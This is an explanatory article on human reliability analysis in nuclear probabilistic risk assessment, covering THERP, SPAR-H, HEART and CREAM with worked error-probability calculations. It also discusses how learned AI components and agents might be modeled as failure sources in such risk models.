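# Human reliability analysis as a precedent for modeling AI components

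## What human reliability analysis does and where it came from

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the study of how people's failures contribute to the risk of a technical system. It is part of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which models the probabilities of equipment and human failures together to estimate the frequency of accidents. The analyst identifies where people could fail and what would cause each failure, then assigns a probability to it. HRA began in nuclear weapons work and developed further in nuclear power. *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) lists the car industry, oil production and air-traffic control among its later users.

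Analysts include people in risk models because human error appears in most accident records. Boring and Gertman (2016), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Training Course*, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reproduce figures from a 1994 handbook in which human error is a root cause of 65 to 85 percent of incidents in commercial nuclear power and 60 to 87 percent in airlines. These percentages may be too high, because an investigator who looks for human error will usually find it. The same course cites the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who treats an error as the start of an investigation rather than its conclusion. Even so, a risk model that covered only equipment such as pumps and valves would leave out many causes of accidents.

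### An operator action inside a risk model

Most PRAs use two kinds of diagram, event trees and fault trees. An event tree begins with an initiating event, which disturbs the plant, and then forks once for each safety function, with one branch if the function works and one if it fails. Each path through the tree ends in a stable plant, in damage to the reactor core, or in a transfer to another tree. A fault tree breaks one of those failures down into smaller events joined by AND and OR gates, until the analyst reaches events whose probabilities someone can estimate. An OR gate roughly adds the probabilities of its input events if they are small, and an AND gate multiplies them if the events are independent.

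Boring and Gertman work through the loss of main feedwater in a pressurized water reactor. Feedwater goes to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor, so without it the reactor loses its normal cooling. The reactor should shut down and an emergency feedwater system should start by itself. If emergency feedwater fails, the crew can use feed and bleed, in which relief valves are opened to let heat and pressure out of the reactor's cooling circuit while high-pressure pumps inject water to replace what escapes. Feed and bleed generally needs an operator to act. The full event tree has ten forks and thirteen end states, of which six are safe, five are core damage and two lead into other trees.

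Feed and bleed is one of the ten forks. In the fault tree beneath it, the event "operator fails to initiate" the injection sits alongside the hardware failures, with a probability of 0.006. Take invented round numbers for everything else. Suppose the plant loses main feedwater once in ten years and emergency feedwater then fails one time in a thousand. The path in which the crew also fails to start feed and bleed has a frequency of

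0.1 per year × 0.001 × 0.006 = 0.0000006 per year,

or about once in 1.7 million years. If the true human figure is 0.06, this path is ten times as frequent. Nothing else in the multiplication will correct a bad guess about the crew.

The same fault tree has a second value for the same action, with the same pumps and people but in a worse situation. If the reactor has failed to shut down, the probability that the operator fails to start the injection is 0.04, nearly seven times higher.

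### The vocabulary

The failure to start feed and bleed is a human failure event (HFE), which is people's failure to achieve a function that the PRA requires. Its probability, 0.006 here, is the human error probability (HEP). Analysts usually begin with a nominal HEP, a starting value for that type of task, and then adjust it. As a rough guide, Boring and Gertman put ordinary performance between 1 failure in 100 and 1 in 1,000, very good performance between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, and poor performance at 1 in 10 or worse. To save work, an analyst may first give an HFE a deliberately high HEP, such as 0.5, and study it in detail only if it then matters to the result.

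A human error probability (HEP) is specific to a task and its conditions, and often doesn't transfer well to others. The course illustrates this with a concert pianist playing the first movement of Mozart's concerto K. 453, which has 3,996 critical keystrokes. A standard error range for routine repetitive tasks, 0.003 to 0.01 per operation, would predict between 12 and 40 wrong notes per performance, far too many for a concert pianist.

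Performance-shaping factors (PSFs) are conditions that raise or lower an HEP, such as training, the quality of the written procedure, available time, noise, and stress. There is no agreed list. Boring notes that methods use from one factor, usually time, to as many as fifty.

Dependence is the change in the probability of one failure given that an earlier one has occurred. One sample fault tree in the course concerns two valves that operators must close. The probability of failing to close the first is 0.01, and the probability of then failing to close the second is 0.5, so the probability of failing to close both is 0.005. The 0.5 makes sense if whatever led the operator to miss the first valve is still present at the second. If the analyst had treated the two failures as independent, with a probability of 0.01 each, the result would have been 0.0001, which is fifty times smaller.

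Recovery, which means detecting and correcting an error before it has its consequence, lowers the probability of failure. For example, a second person might check a valve that a technician left in the wrong position. The analyst multiplies the probability of the original error by the probability that the checker misses it. Dependence can raise the second probability, because a checker who trusts the technician may not look very hard.

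An error of omission is a required action that nobody takes, or takes too late, such as failing to open a manual relief valve. An error of commission is an action that makes the situation worse. In 2010, operators at the H.B. Robinson plant in South Carolina reset a protective relay on the main generator after an electrical fault and a fire, which sent power back into the faulted equipment and started a second fire. Errors of commission are often sensible practice applied to the wrong situation, which makes them hard to list in advance. The American standard for probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) excludes malevolent behavior from its definition of human error, so an ordinary human error probability (HEP) does not cover sabotage.

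Analysts also sort HFEs by when they happen. Some occur before the accident and go unnoticed, such as when a technician miscalibrates an instrument or a maintenance crew forgets to put a backup pump back into service. Others start the accident. PRAs usually include these in the frequency of the initiating event instead of modeling them individually, though at a shut-down plant they can be significant enough to need separate treatment. In 2002, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio came close to such an accident because staff had overlooked boric acid corrosion until only three-eighths of an inch of steel cladding remained at one place on the reactor vessel head. A rupture there would have caused a loss-of-coolant accident. The remaining HFEs are failures in responding to the accident, such as not starting feed and bleed. They get most of the attention in HRA because the crew has to diagnose what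 is happening under time pressure.

### From weapons assembly to reactors

Human reliability analysis began with work on nuclear weapons. *A Method for Performing a Human-Factors Reliability Analysis* (Swain, 1963) reports that Sandia Corporation, a contractor to the US Atomic Energy Commission, had estimated the effect of human errors on a nuclear weapon system about ten years earlier. Human error was a particular concern for Sandia because its weapons had to be highly reliable and the design philosophy ruled out field tests, so mistakes made in the factory could stay hidden.

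His colleague Rook (1962), in *Reduction of Human Error in Industrial Production*, examined about 23,000 production defects and concluded that human error had directly caused 82 percent of them. For example, an assembler might swap two wires because one has a purple tracer and the other a blue one, or let a soldering iron touch insulation and burn it. Rook wanted to study such errors with the same detachment as hardware faults. He thought that better training and motivation seldom cut errors by more than a factor of three or four, while a change of procedure could often cut them by several orders of magnitude.

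He also borrowed the reliability engineer's arithmetic. Let *P* be the probability of a given error each time a worker performs an operation, *F* the probability that the error makes the product fail, and *n* the number of times the operation occurs. The probability of at least one such failure in the product is then

*Q* = 1 − (1 − *FP*)ⁿ.

With *P* = 0.001, *F* = 0.1 and *n* = 100, *Q* is about 1 percent. Rook ranked the types of error by *Q* to decide which to fix first. The formula holds only if each repetition is an independent trial. That assumption is reasonable for a slip with a soldering iron, but much less so for a worker who has misunderstood the drawing.

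Swain turned this into a general procedure, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), and acknowledged that its steps were those of an ordinary reliability study with people in place of hardware. French, of Manchester Business School, also describes early human reliability analysis as treating humans like any other component. Even then, the likeness was only partial. Swain warned that error rates from psychology laboratories were often a hundred or more times higher than those in the field, partly because experimenters designed their tests to produce errors, and that predicting human behavior was still an art as well as a science.

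Swain presented an early version of THERP at a Human Factors Society symposium in 1962. In 1969 he discussed its use in nuclear power with Jens Rasmussen of Denmark's Risø laboratory, and in 1975 THERP appeared in WASH-1400, the US government's study of reactor accident risk. According to a chapter in the National Academy of Engineering's *Frontiers of Engineering*, that study contained the first widely available public guidance on HRA. The subject became more urgent after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in which operators cut off water that the reactor needed. Swain and Henry Guttmann published the full THERP handbook in 1983.

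Many more methods followed. The NRC funded some, the American electricity industry's research institute others, and organizations outside the United States still more. Boring cites a 2009 review that counted 39. In *An Overview of the Evolution of Human Reliability Analysis*, Forester, Cooper and colleagues (2009) write that methods since WASH-1400 have come to account better for the conditions that lead people into unsafe actions. Agreement between analysts did not obviously improve. In 1963 Swain reported that the predictions of Sandia's two specialists differed by no more than about 30 percent, but they were only two people in one organization. In 2006 the NRC's *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices* listed two frequent criticisms of HRA: practitioners treated human performance inconsistently, and methods with different assumptions could give different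 results.

### The dispute over generations

People in the field distinguish first-generation from second-generation methods but don't agree on what separates them. Erik Hollnagel, who published a method called CREAM in 1998, based the distinction on cognition, arguing that the older methods left it out of their performance shaping factors (PSFs). ATHEANA, a method that the NRC sponsored, became associated with a different distinction, between methods that neglect the context of an error and methods that examine it closely. Some writers classify methods by whether they deal with errors of commission, and many use the terms only to mean old and new.

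Boring applies these tests to SPAR-H, a simplified 2005 descendant of THERP. SPAR-H has a model of human information processing, so it is second generation by Hollnagel's test. It does less with context, so it is first generation, or perhaps "1.5", by the ATHEANA test. It barely distinguishes errors of omission from errors of commission, which also suggests first generation, but its date suggests second. Boring adds that the THERP handbook already discussed cognition, context and commission. He was writing for THERP's fiftieth anniversary and was probably sympathetic to it, but the SPAR-H example doesn't depend on that.

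So the labels are a poor guide to whether a method suits a given job. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took a more practical approach and asked what each method can and cannot support. For example, a method that predicts failure only from the time available is not enough on its own for an analyst who needs to know why a crew would fail. Some authors now describe a third generation of methods, which simulate operators on a computer, but in 2016 Boring and Gertman did not consider them ready for general use.

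### Learned components

A learned component is a system part whose behavior comes from training on data, such as an image classifier that looks for cracks in a weld or a language-model agent that reads plant alarms and recommends or takes an action. An analyst adding such a component to a PRA might start as they would with a pump, by counting its failures, dividing by the number of demands, and entering the result in the fault tree. This works for pumps because many similar pumps do similar work, and a failed pump usually just stops delivering water.

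A learned component's measured error rate depends heavily on the inputs and conditions in the test. A hypothetical classifier might err on 0.1 percent of ordinary images and 20 percent of images taken through steam. If 1 percent of the test images contain steam, its measured error rate is about 0.3 percent. During an accident, half the images might contain steam, and the rate would rise to about 10 percent although the classifier is unchanged. The distribution of inputs and conditions that a component meets in use is its operational profile, and this profile changes in an accident. Pumps have a similar problem to some extent, for example when a room floods, but engineers can usually name the physical conditions that affect them. With a learned component, nobody may know which features of the input matter until it fails on them.

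An AI component can also fail by doing the wrong thing. If an AI adviser crashes and shows a blank screen, the failure resembles that of a pump, and the crew will at least notice it. An adviser that confidently recommends the wrong valve has made an error more like the relay reset at H.B. Robinson. A fork marked "works" and "fails" doesn't distinguish these two failures, so an analyst who wants to show the difference has to add branches for the harmful actions the component might take. An agent with access to many controls could need a very large number of these branches.

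Engineers install two pumps because, if each fails one time in a hundred and the failures are independent, both fail only one time in ten thousand. A second copy of a trained model may add almost no reliability, because copies that receive the same input will tend to make the same mistake. PRA can represent common-cause failure, where several components fail from one shared cause. The emergency feedwater fault tree in the NRC course, for example, includes a single event, with a probability of 0.000425, that disables the whole system. Engineers can estimate such numbers from decades of records on similar equipment. A newly trained model has no such history, and an update can replace every copy of it on the same day.

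People share some of these traits. Crews do worse in unfamiliar conditions and take wrong actions, and crews who trained on the same simulator can share a misconception. At H.B. Robinson, the simulator had taught operators to expect the wrong plant response. Ordinary software shares other traits, since a fault in a program is present in every copy and causes a failure when a particular input triggers it. Hardware has the most settled mathematics and the best records. An analyst modeling a learned component has to borrow an existing approach and treat the component as a person, as hardware or as software. That choice determines what data to collect, which conditions to vary and how much credit to give a second copy or a human checker.

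## THERP: estimating one task step by step

In THERP, the analyst breaks a job into steps, looks up an error probability for each step in the tables of Swain and Guttmann's handbook, adjusts it for the conditions and combines the results. The handbook's companion volume, *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983), applies the tables to a small loss-of-coolant accident at a hypothetical plant. Water is leaking slowly from the reactor's cooling circuit, and pumps are replacing it from a storage tank. When the tank runs low, the crew has to switch to the water that has collected in a sump under the reactor. About an hour into the accident, someone must leave the control room and prepare valves for the switch.

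### From the job to a list of errors

The analyst first questions an operator who knows the procedure, until the analyst could almost do the job. The answers go into a task analysis, a table with a row for each item of equipment that lists what the operator does to it, where it is, and which errors are likely. The job here involves thirteen valves and a set of watertight doors on three levels of the plant.

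In the example, operators think of the work on each level as one job, so Bell and Swain count one possible omission per level. They rule out choosing the wrong valve because the valve on the first level is the only one in its stairwell and the others are too large or too isolated to confuse with their neighbors. They also add the possibility that the senior operator in the control room forgets to order the work, an error that isn't in the table.

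These four errors go into an HRA event tree. It resembles the event trees of a PRA, but each fork is a step that a person gets right or wrong. The left branch is success and the right branch is failure, and every probability after the first fork is conditional on what happened before it. Any one of the four errors fails this task, so Bell and Swain don't follow a branch beyond its first error, and the tree has one success path with a failure branch at each of its four forks.

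### Putting in the numbers

Each of the four errors has a nominal HEP of 0.01. For the senior operator's error, this is the handbook's value for failing to carry out a plant policy. The operator in the field won't have the written procedure with them, so the other three values come from the row for three items in a table on remembering spoken instructions.

The tables assume normal working conditions, and this is an emergency. Bell and Swain double all four HEPs for moderately high stress, then double the three field HEPs again because the operator is wearing hot, uncomfortable protective clothing. Finally, they halve the senior operator's HEP, since a colleague may remind him. (They assume considerable dependence between the two, or the reminder would be worth much more.)

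| Error | Nominal HEP | After stress | After clothing | After reminder | Probability of this failure path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior operator doesn't order the work | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.0100 |
| Field operator omits first level | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.99 × 0.04 = 0.0396 |
| Omits second level | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.99 × 0.96 × 0.04 = 0.0380 |
| Omits third level | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.99 × 0.96² × 0.04 = 0.0365 |

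The probabilities of the four failure paths add up to 0.124, or about one failure in eight. Subtracting the probability that all four steps succeed from 1 gives the same answer: 1 − 0.99 × 0.96³ = 0.124.

The estimate of one in eight is high, partly because it is deliberately pessimistic. Bell and Swain concede that some analysts would find the two doublings unreasonable. At this stage they also leave out the chance of recovery through the procedure's instruction to recheck everything afterwards. Starting with an inflated HEP saves work, because if the accident sequence is unimportant even then, nobody needs to refine the estimate.

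The handbook's values apply to people with at least six months in the job. For a novice under this level of stress, the multiplier is four instead of two. If the field operator were a novice, each of the three field HEPs would be 0.08 and the total would rise to 0.23.

The control-room half of the same procedure has 27 possible errors. In the example, the engineers who model the plant judge that nine would cause failure and sixteen would not, and they set two aside for separate study. The nine errors give a failure probability of 0.0815. Accounting for an alarm that would remind the crew about the low tank reduces this to 0.0726. The largest remaining contributors are misreading a pressure chart and misreading a graph of permitted temperatures and pressures. The analysis multiplies the probabilities of these two errors by five to account for stress, because monitoring demands more of an operator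 than throwing a switch. Replacing the chart with a digital meter and making the graph clearer reduces the total to 0.0424.

Comparisons like this are probably THERP's safest use. A stated purpose of the final version of Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* was to help people spot designs and procedures that invite error. In the draft, Swain and Guttmann (1980) made a modest claim for their probabilities, which they thought adequate for ranking alternatives within a plant and for "gross comparisons among plants". A PRA requires more than that because it uses the absolute number.

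### Medians and error factors

Each HEP in the tables comes with an error factor (EF) that expresses its uncertainty. The HEP is usually the median of a lognormal distribution, meaning the logarithm of the probability is normally distributed. Dividing the median by the EF gives the 5th percentile, and multiplying the two gives the 95th. The nominal HEP of 0.01 has an EF of 3, so its range is 0.0033 to 0.03. Bell and Swain widen the EF to 5 for the field operator's adjusted HEP of 0.04, which gives a range of 0.008 to 0.2.

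A lognormal distribution has a long upper tail, so its mean is higher than its median. With σ = ln(EF)/1.645,

mean = median × exp(σ²/2).

The mean is 1.25 times the median for an EF of 3, 1.6 times for an EF of 5, and 2.7 times for an EF of 10. In the field task, using means instead of medians raises the failure probability from 0.124 to about 0.19, if the uncertainties are independent. An analyst who enters medians into a risk model that requires means will understate the risk.

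The ranges are meant to cover differences between people, plants and circumstances. Bell and Swain say the ranges are subjective judgments, although they look like statistical confidence limits.

### The diagnosis curve

Everything so far assumes that the crew knows what is wrong with the plant. The example takes a correct diagnosis as its starting point. When an analyst can't assume that, the handbook has a separate model, the nominal diagnosis curve, which doesn't split the job into steps at all. It gives the probability that the control-room team as a whole has still not diagnosed the event a given number of minutes after a compelling signal. The main values in the 1983 handbook are:

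| Minutes since the signal | Median probability of no correct diagnosis | Error factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | none |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 30 | 0.001 | 10 |
| 60 | 0.0001 | 30 |
| 1,500 (about a day) | 0.00001 | 30 |

If *D* is the probability of failing to diagnose in time and *A* is the probability of failing at the actions that follow, the total probability of failure is *D* + (1 − *D*)*A*. With *A* = 0.124 from the field task, the total would be 0.21 with 10 minutes for diagnosis and 0.13 with 20 minutes. With an hour, the diagnosis term would be negligible, because a missed diagnosis is over a thousand times less likely, according to the curve, than a failure in the field work.

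That is a strong claim to rest on time alone. More time helps a crew still looking for the answer, but it may do little for a crew that has settled on the wrong one. Bell and Swain cite diagnosis errors as an example of "very uncertain" data and suggest that analysts vary such values to see whether the result changes. They also note that for some events the crew rehearses a fixed rule so well that there is little left to diagnose, and that in those cases the analyst should assess how good the rehearsal is.

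### Where the values came from

Data from reactors was very scarce. Bell and Swain say that most of the HEPs are extrapolated from jobs elsewhere with similar demands, such as reading a similar kind of dial. The draft handbook's sources include nuclear plants and their simulators, process industries, industrial and military records, field studies, laboratory experiments with artificial tasks, and expert opinion. Bell and Swain add that the method's models "have not been validated in the strictest sense", and tell analysts to use better data if they can find any.

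The analyst also uses judgment when applying the tables. In the control-room example, the handbook treats the chance of misreading an indicator lamp as negligible, but Bell and Swain enter 0.001 to keep the branch on the tree. In an exercise about restoring a pump system after a test, the handbook has no value for an operator who starts with the written procedure and finishes from memory. Bell and Swain reason that the HEP should lie between 0.01 and 0.05, and use 0.02, double the lower value. For a technician adjusting amplifiers under time pressure, they use 0.001, which they call "a reasonably small number that reflects our feeling" that stress can disrupt even easy tasks.

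Bell and Swain disclose all of this. The final figure of 0.0815 is an estimate, although it looks like a measurement. Bell and Swain print the extra decimal places only to show the arithmetic and expect analysts to round.

### The case against splitting a task into steps

Bell and Swain write that the aim is to "treat the relevant human actions as components in system operation". The main criticism of THERP is that people don't behave like components. They act on their understanding of the situation, and if it is wrong, many steps go wrong together. Hollnagel's complaint that older methods neglected cognition is a version of this criticism. Even in a training course for the regulator, the NRC, Kelly and Boring (2009) question the analogy with hardware. Their course, *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, shows the standard curve of equipment failure over a product's life and answers "No!" to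 the question of whether it fits people.

The field task shows the difficulty, because its tree has a branch for forgetting each level but none for an operator who believes the leak is somewhere else and competently prepares the wrong system. Bell and Swain say that analysts usually ask whether people follow a given instruction correctly, and only occasionally consider actions outside the procedure. The published total also leaves out the action where misunderstanding mattered most, throttling the pumps that inject water into the reactor. Bell and Swain set aside the two control-room errors involving this action for a separate study, prompted by Three Mile Island, where operators had cut back that water because they misread the state of the plant.

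The answer also depends on how finely the analyst divides the task. Bell and Swain count three field omissions because operators see the work as three jobs. An analyst who counted all thirteen valves and the doors separately, and kept 0.04 for each, would get a failure probability of 0.44 instead of 0.124. An analyst using the handbook's table could not do exactly this, since its values change with the number of items to remember, but the choice of unit still has a large effect on the result.

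Ignoring a shared cause can make the estimate too high as well as too low. If the field operator either remembered all three levels or forgot all three, the failure probability would be 1 − 0.99 × 0.96, or about 0.05, less than half the original figure. Errors that occur together cause fewer failed attempts when every step has to succeed, but more when one step is a backup for another. In the backup case, assuming independence makes the system look too safe. A more serious problem is that the tree omits the misunderstanding, and correcting for dependence doesn't add it.

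### The case for it

THERP's defenders can point out that it includes diagnosis, dependence and stress, however roughly, but their better argument is that its estimates can be traced. Bell and Swain require the analyst to record the table and row behind each HEP, every adjustment and every assumption, so that another analyst could repeat the work and get a similar result. Someone who thinks 0.124 is too high can find the doubling for protective clothing, remove it and recalculate. An expert who just says "about one in ten" may be closer to the truth, but a critic can't check how the expert reached that number.

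Traceability also made the method easy to teach. Before the companion volume was published, about 30 people from the United States and abroad, some with almost no background in human performance, worked through its exercises, and their results guided revisions to both books. Kelly and Boring's 2009 course still included THERP's tables and a set of exercises, 26 years after the final handbook. Long use shows that analysts find the values convenient and regulators accept them, but only comparison with real crews can show whether the values are accurate.

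### Multiplying the steps of an AI agent

One might apply the same arithmetic to an AI agent that carries out a long task. If the agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, the calculation gives a probability of 0.99²⁰, or 82 percent, that it completes 20 steps, and 37 percent that it completes 100. This is the success path of an HRA event tree with the same probability at every fork.

Multiplying the probabilities of getting each step right is exact if each probability is conditional on all the earlier steps having gone right, which is how Bell and Swain define the forks of their tree. A success rate averaged over many separate steps lacks this condition, so multiplying it across a task assumes that the steps are independent, that the rate stays the same throughout, and that the agent never repairs a mistake.

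Suppose an agent misunderstands its instructions in 5 percent of runs and then fails at one step in five, while in the other 95 percent it fails at one step in a thousand. Its average success rate per step is 98.9 percent. Multiplying that rate over 20 steps predicts failure in 20 percent of runs, but only 7 percent fail, because the errors are concentrated in a few bad runs. The prediction could as easily be too low if the tests gave each step a correct history but the agent in use had to build on its own earlier work. Someone who wanted to improve this agent would also learn little from the average about where to start, since it misunderstood the instructions in about 70 percent of the failed runs.

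## SPAR-H, HEART and CREAM: adjusting an error rate to its context

A THERP analyst needs a table entry that resembles the task, and often there isn't one. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) describes matching new tasks to listed ones as inflexible and prone to mismatches. Other methods start from a few broad task types, or none, and most of the analyst's effort goes into the performance shaping factors. SPAR-H, which Idaho National Laboratory developed for the NRC, has two task types. HEART, which Jeremy Williams introduced in Britain in the mid-1980s, has eight main ones. The basic version of Hollnagel's CREAM has none, and the analyst estimates the error probability from the conditions alone.

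The three methods also make different assumptions about how context affects people. In SPAR-H, each bad condition multiplies the HEP by a fixed amount. In HEART, the analyst decides how much of a condition's maximum effect applies. In CREAM, the conditions together affect how people work, which can range from planning ahead to acting almost at random, and the error probability depends on that. SPAR-H matters most to American regulators. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2006 evaluation of methods commonly used in US regulation included SPAR-H but not HEART or CREAM.

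### A SPAR-H estimate from start to finish

In SPAR-H, diagnosis means all the mental work in a task, from interpreting instruments to simply deciding to act, and has a nominal HEP of 0.01. Action means carrying out the decision, for example by turning a switch, and has a nominal HEP of 0.001. Most HFEs involve both. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011), written for the NRC's analysts, requires them to justify leaving either one out.

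The analyst then rates eight PSFs. A nominal rating has a multiplier of 1, and the other ratings in the 2005 edition have these multipliers:

| PSF | Worse than nominal | Better than nominal |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | Barely adequate 10; inadequate: failure certain | Extra 0.1; expansive 0.01 |
| Stress | High 2; extreme 5 | None |
| Complexity | Moderate 2; high 5 | Obvious diagnosis 0.1 (diagnosis only) |
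| Experience and training | Low: 10 for diagnosis, 3 for action | High 0.5 |
| Procedures | Poor 5; incomplete 20; not available 50 | Diagnostic or symptom-oriented 0.5 (diagnosis only) |
| Ergonomics and interface | Poor 10; missing or misleading 50 | Good 0.5 |
| Fitness for duty | Degraded 5; unfit: failure certain | None |
| Work processes | Poor: 2 for diagnosis, 5 for action | Good: 0.8 for diagnosis, 0.5 for action |

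Symptom-oriented procedures let a crew keep the plant safe by responding to its readings, without first working out what went wrong. "Work processes" is a catch-all for communication, supervision, planning and safety culture. The time rating compares the time available with the time the task requires, so twenty minutes may be expansive for one task and inadequate for another. Whaley and colleagues tell the analyst to allot enough time for the action first and the rest to diagnosis.

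Take the decision to start feed and bleed after all feedwater has failed, with invented conditions. The analyst judges that the threat to the plant puts the crew under high stress (2), that several simultaneous failures make the situation highly complex (5), and that the procedure is ambiguous about when to start (5). The other five PSFs are nominal. The HEP for diagnosis is then

0.01 × 2 × 5 × 5 = 0.5.

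If the crew had no procedure at all, the same multiplication would give 5, which can't be a probability. The 2005 manual therefore has a correction for cases where three or more PSFs are worse than nominal. With *N* as the nominal HEP and *C* as the product of all the multipliers,

HEP = *NC* / (*N*(*C* − 1) + 1) = 0.5 / 1.49 ≈ 0.34.

The formula multiplies the odds of failure, rather than the probability, by *C*. A nominal HEP of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by 50 gives odds of 50 to 99, which is a probability of 50/149, or about 0.34. The probability stays below 1 however large *C* is, and when the product *NC* is small, the correction hardly changes the answer.

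The action is easier because the switches are familiar and the steps for using them are clear. Only the stress multiplier applies, so the HEP is 0.001 × 2 = 0.002. Combining the diagnosis and action HEPs as in THERP gives about 0.337. The fault tree in the NRC's training course used 0.006 as the probability of failing to start the injection. Replacing that with 0.337 would make the path to core damage about 56 times as frequent.

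It isn't entirely clear when to use the correction. Whaley and colleagues present it as a remedy for HEPs that would exceed 1, so on that reading the 0.5 for diagnosis would stand. Under the 2005 rule, adding a negative PSF can lower the HEP. Barely adequate time and a poor interface each have a multiplier of 10, so together they raise the HEP for diagnosis to 1.0. If the analyst then adds high stress, there are three negative PSFs, so the correction applies and the HEP falls to 0.67. Applying the correction in every case would remove this anomaly, because the HEP would be 0.50 before the stress is added and 0.67 after.

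Giving every PSF its best rating produces an HEP for diagnosis of one in a million. Whaley and colleagues suggest a floor of 1 in 100,000 for any single HEP. They point out that men in their forties die of heart attacks at a rate of about one in a million per hour, so at such low probabilities the analyst would have to include the operator's death and many other unlikely events that nobody has modeled.

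### Where the multipliers came from

Blackman, who helped to create SPAR-H, and Boring are unusually open in their paper about where the method's numbers come from. They trace the nominal HEP for diagnosis to the THERP handbook's probability of failing to diagnose an event within 30 minutes. The figure is ten times the value on the nominal diagnosis curve, because it comes from a more pessimistic curve for initial screening. The multipliers for time follow the same screening curve, with 20 minutes as "barely adequate", an hour as "extra" and a day as "expansive".

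Other links between SPAR-H and THERP are looser. The complexity multipliers of 2 and 5 come from a THERP table about alarms that sound together, in which the HEP is 0.001 for three alarms, 0.002 for four and 0.005 for six. SPAR-H analysts apply these multipliers to complexity of any kind, including ambiguous instruments and awkward physical work. For missing procedures, the 1995 edition cited a THERP table in which performance without written materials is twice as bad, but it used a multiplier of 10. The current multiplier of 50 matches an entry in a different table.

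Some values are not based on data. The 1995 developers chose 10 for poor teamwork because they judged it about as bad as poor training or missing procedures. The 1999 revision introduced multipliers below 1 for good conditions, and Boring and Blackman write that these came from expert judgment, without a direct link to THERP or to empirical data. The developers also took guidance from HEART on fitness for duty, and from both HEART and CREAM on work processes, so similar answers from SPAR-H and HEART for a tired crew are weak evidence that either is right.

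Boring and Blackman acknowledge that the underlying effects may not multiply and that the PSFs may not be independent. They claim that the method helps organize and quantify human contributions to risk, not that it guarantees valid HEPs.

### HEART's weighted effects

A HEART analyst first chooses a generic task type. The nominal HEPs run from 0.55, for a totally unfamiliar task that someone performs at speed with no real idea of the consequences, to 0.00002, for responding correctly to a system command with help from an automated supervisory system. The analyst then picks the relevant PSFs from a list of 38, which Williams called error-producing conditions. Each has a maximum multiplier *E*, and the analyst assesses what proportion *A* of that maximum applies, from 0 to 1. With *N* as the nominal HEP,

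HEP = *N* × [(*E*₁ − 1)*A*₁ + 1] × [(*E*₂ − 1)*A*₂ + 1] × …

A proportion of 0 leaves the HEP unchanged, and a proportion of 1 applies the full multiplier. Unlike in SPAR-H, conditions can only raise the HEP, because the nominal HEP is already the value for good conditions.

In a standard example, an operator has to isolate a bypass line in a process plant. The task involves restoring or shifting a system by following a procedure, with some checking, and its nominal HEP is 0.003. The operator is inexperienced, is used to the opposite technique, and doesn't realize that the job is hazardous. There are rumors that the plant will close, and the managers want to keep it running although it badly needs maintenance.

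| Condition | Maximum multiplier | Assessed proportion | Multiplier used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperience | 3 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Opposite technique | 6 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Misjudged risk | 4 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| Conflicting objectives | 2.5 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Low morale | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.12 |

The product of the five multipliers is about 90, so the HEP is 0.27. An analyst who set every proportion 0.2 lower would get 0.12, and the method provides no way to tell which analyst was right. The list is still useful for deciding what the plant should fix. Retraining the operator until the old habit no longer mattered would reduce the HEP to about 0.045, whereas restoring morale would only reduce it to 0.24.

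HEART is quick to use and applies to almost any industry. Critics complain that Williams never fully released the data behind the multipliers, which makes them hard to check. The proportions are the analyst's opinion of one situation, with no data behind them. HEART also treats its conditions as independent when it multiplies their effects. Two of the five here are probably not independent, because an inexperienced operator is more likely to misjudge the risk.

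### CREAM's control modes

A multiplier implies that a crew in trouble does the same job as before, with more mistakes. Hollnagel thought that people under bad conditions work differently. He described four control modes, which differ in how people choose their next action, and gave each a range of error probabilities:

| Control mode | How people choose what to do next | Probability of error |
|---|---|---|
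| Strategic | They look ahead and consider wider goals | 0.000005 to 0.01 |
| Tactical | They follow a known procedure or rule | 0.001 to 0.1 |
| Opportunistic | They respond to whatever stands out, with little planning | 0.01 to 0.5 |
| Scrambled | They act with little or no thought, as in a panic | 0.1 to 1.0 |

The analyst finds the mode by rating nine PSFs, which Hollnagel called common performance conditions. They cover the organization, working conditions, the interface, procedures, the number of simultaneous goals, available time, time of day, training and teamwork. Each condition improves performance, reduces it or has no significant effect, depending on its rating. The analyst counts how many conditions improve performance and how many reduce it, then looks up the two counts on a chart divided into the four modes. Many reducing conditions and few improving ones lead to the scrambled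 mode, and the reverse leads to the strategic mode.

Hollnagel made some allowance for conditions that influence one another. Teamwork, for example, depends partly on the organization and on training. If the analyst rates teamwork as having no significant effect but both of those conditions reduce performance, teamwork counts as reducing it too. Four of the nine conditions have such rules.

The control modes address the complaint that THERP treats people like components. An event tree built from the procedure can represent a crew that occasionally skips a step, but not a crew in the scrambled mode, which is no longer working through the procedure. The scrambled mode seems to describe a confused control room better than a larger multiplier does. The counting is much cruder than the idea, though, because an unfavorable time of day counts as much as inadequate training, and a slightly bad condition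 counts as much as a terrible one.

The ranges are also wide and overlap. An error probability of 0.05 is compatible with both the tactical and the opportunistic mode, and the strategic range spans a factor of 2,000. A range can show an analyst which tasks need more study, but a PRA needs a single value for each HFE. CREAM's extended version provides one. The analyst identifies the cognitive failure mode most likely to occur, such as a faulty diagnosis, and then, much as in SPAR-H, multiplies its nominal probability by weights for the nine conditions.

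### Overlapping and correlated conditions

Bad conditions tend to occur together. A crew that is short of time is usually under stress, and a poor procedure makes a task more complex. In *A Data-Informed Model of Performance Shaping Factors*, Groth (2009) observes that almost every set of PSFs contains such interdependencies, but few HRA methods account for them.

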